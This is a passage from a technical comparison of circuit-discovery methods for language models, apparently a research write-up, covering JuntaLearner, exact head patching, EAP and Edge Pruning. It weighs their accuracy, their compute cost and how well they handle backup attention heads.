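With one default configuration per model, JuntaLearner did about as well as exact single-head patching. The tuned version did better, but its scores are the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each combination, so part of its lead may come from picking the best configuration after seeing the results. Ranking exact effects by signed value instead of absolute value made a bigger difference than replacing single-head patching with JuntaLearner. Heads that work against the correct answer have large absolute effects, and breaking them raises the logit difference.

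Some differences between models don't show in the averages. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner's default, exact patching and EAP were within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default beat every other method on each measure, averaged over tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three. It tended to select the same heads for every task, so breaking them damaged the other tasks more than the intended one.

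All three defaults leave out witnesses. Holding every eligible witness lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Witnesses explain the IOI reversal well, but the results in the table come from sampling sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that training runs that started with large sets and shrank them beat runs that used single heads throughout, on every model and measure.

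One untuned run of JuntaLearner was also compared with the circuits that Arora and colleagues released for MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. CMD penalises this, and the mean CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution, where lower is better. Matryoshka Attribution was ahead on faithfulness measured by CRS. It keeps good small circuits, while JuntaLearner had higher kill and net, as expected from how each method trains.

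### Does the cost depend on the number of candidates?

JuntaLearner takes

training steps × sets per step × prompt pairs per step

forward and backward passes. Unlike the number of passes for exact patching, this product doesn't contain the number of candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, with 144 and 448 heads, training was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching.

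Vaidyanathan and colleagues claim that the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of candidates. This is true for a fixed number of steps, but a larger pool may need more steps to get an equally good ranking. They used 30 to 90 steps for GPT-2 small and Qwen3, and up to 150 for Llama. One possible reason is that a larger starting set has to be halved more times. For Llama, the default set size shrinks from 142 heads to 7, which takes a little over four halvings. If a search over a million sparse features also started with 14% of the candidates, getting down to 7 would take about 14 halvings. At a fixed number of steps per halving, the computation would more than triple. That is still far less than the thousandfold increase for exact patching, but the gradient for each feature would also contain noise from about 140,000 others in the same set. The experiments stop at 1,024 candidates,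 so they don't show whether the method would still work with a million.

Choosing the settings also takes compute. The search on Llama covered 158 configurations, or about 32 per task. Each run was 4 to 7 times faster than exact patching, so the search for each task took roughly 5 to 8 times as long as patching every head exactly. Using the published default avoids this search, and the untuned results on MIB suggest that the default is a reasonable choice.

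### Shortening the list before a set search

A shorter list helps most when the search tests sets one by one. Llama's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, but 100 heads form only 4,950. The saving is smaller for learned masks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used EAP to discard low-scoring edges in GPT-2 small, then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* had suggested this combination. All three circuits in the next table leave out about 94% of the edges.

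| Method | Accuracy against the hand-built IOI circuit | Logit difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

Combining EAP with Edge Pruning took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone and lost little quality. It also kept four heads that steer the name movers (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), some of which EAP dropped when used alone to produce the small circuit. Gu and colleagues achieved this by setting the first cutoff very low. They tested one task in one model and did not tune the cutoff.

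Those heads are a fairly easy case because breaking one of them does some damage by itself. Backup heads are more likely to be left off the list. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked heads by the exact loss from breaking each one, and the four backups most like name movers placed between 15th and 128th. A search using that ranking would have to keep 128 of the 144 heads to include all four.

Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them placed the same four between 4th and 12th, but the nine heads that detect the repeated name fell between 19th and 139th. Combining the top 26 from breaking with the top 12 from restoring would capture all 13 in a list of at most 38 heads. Choosing these cutoffs required already knowing the 13 heads, and estimating the effects with gradients would add errors. Still, scoring in both directions takes only a few extra passes and protects against losing either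 an AND or an OR pair.

Neither direction finds a completely inactive backup. To find one, the researcher has to remove the strongest heads, score the rest again and add those whose scores rise, as in the comparison of AtP\* scores before and after removing the primary heads.

Set searches also need a stricter rule for excluding targets. With single patches, it is safe to drop any target whose activation is the same on both prompts. The inactive backup B outputs 0 on both, but patching it together with A prevents it from taking over, so dropping B would hide the joint effect. It is still safe to exclude last-layer outputs at every position except the final one. It is also safe to exclude tokens before the first difference between the prompts, because patches at later tokens can't change anything there.
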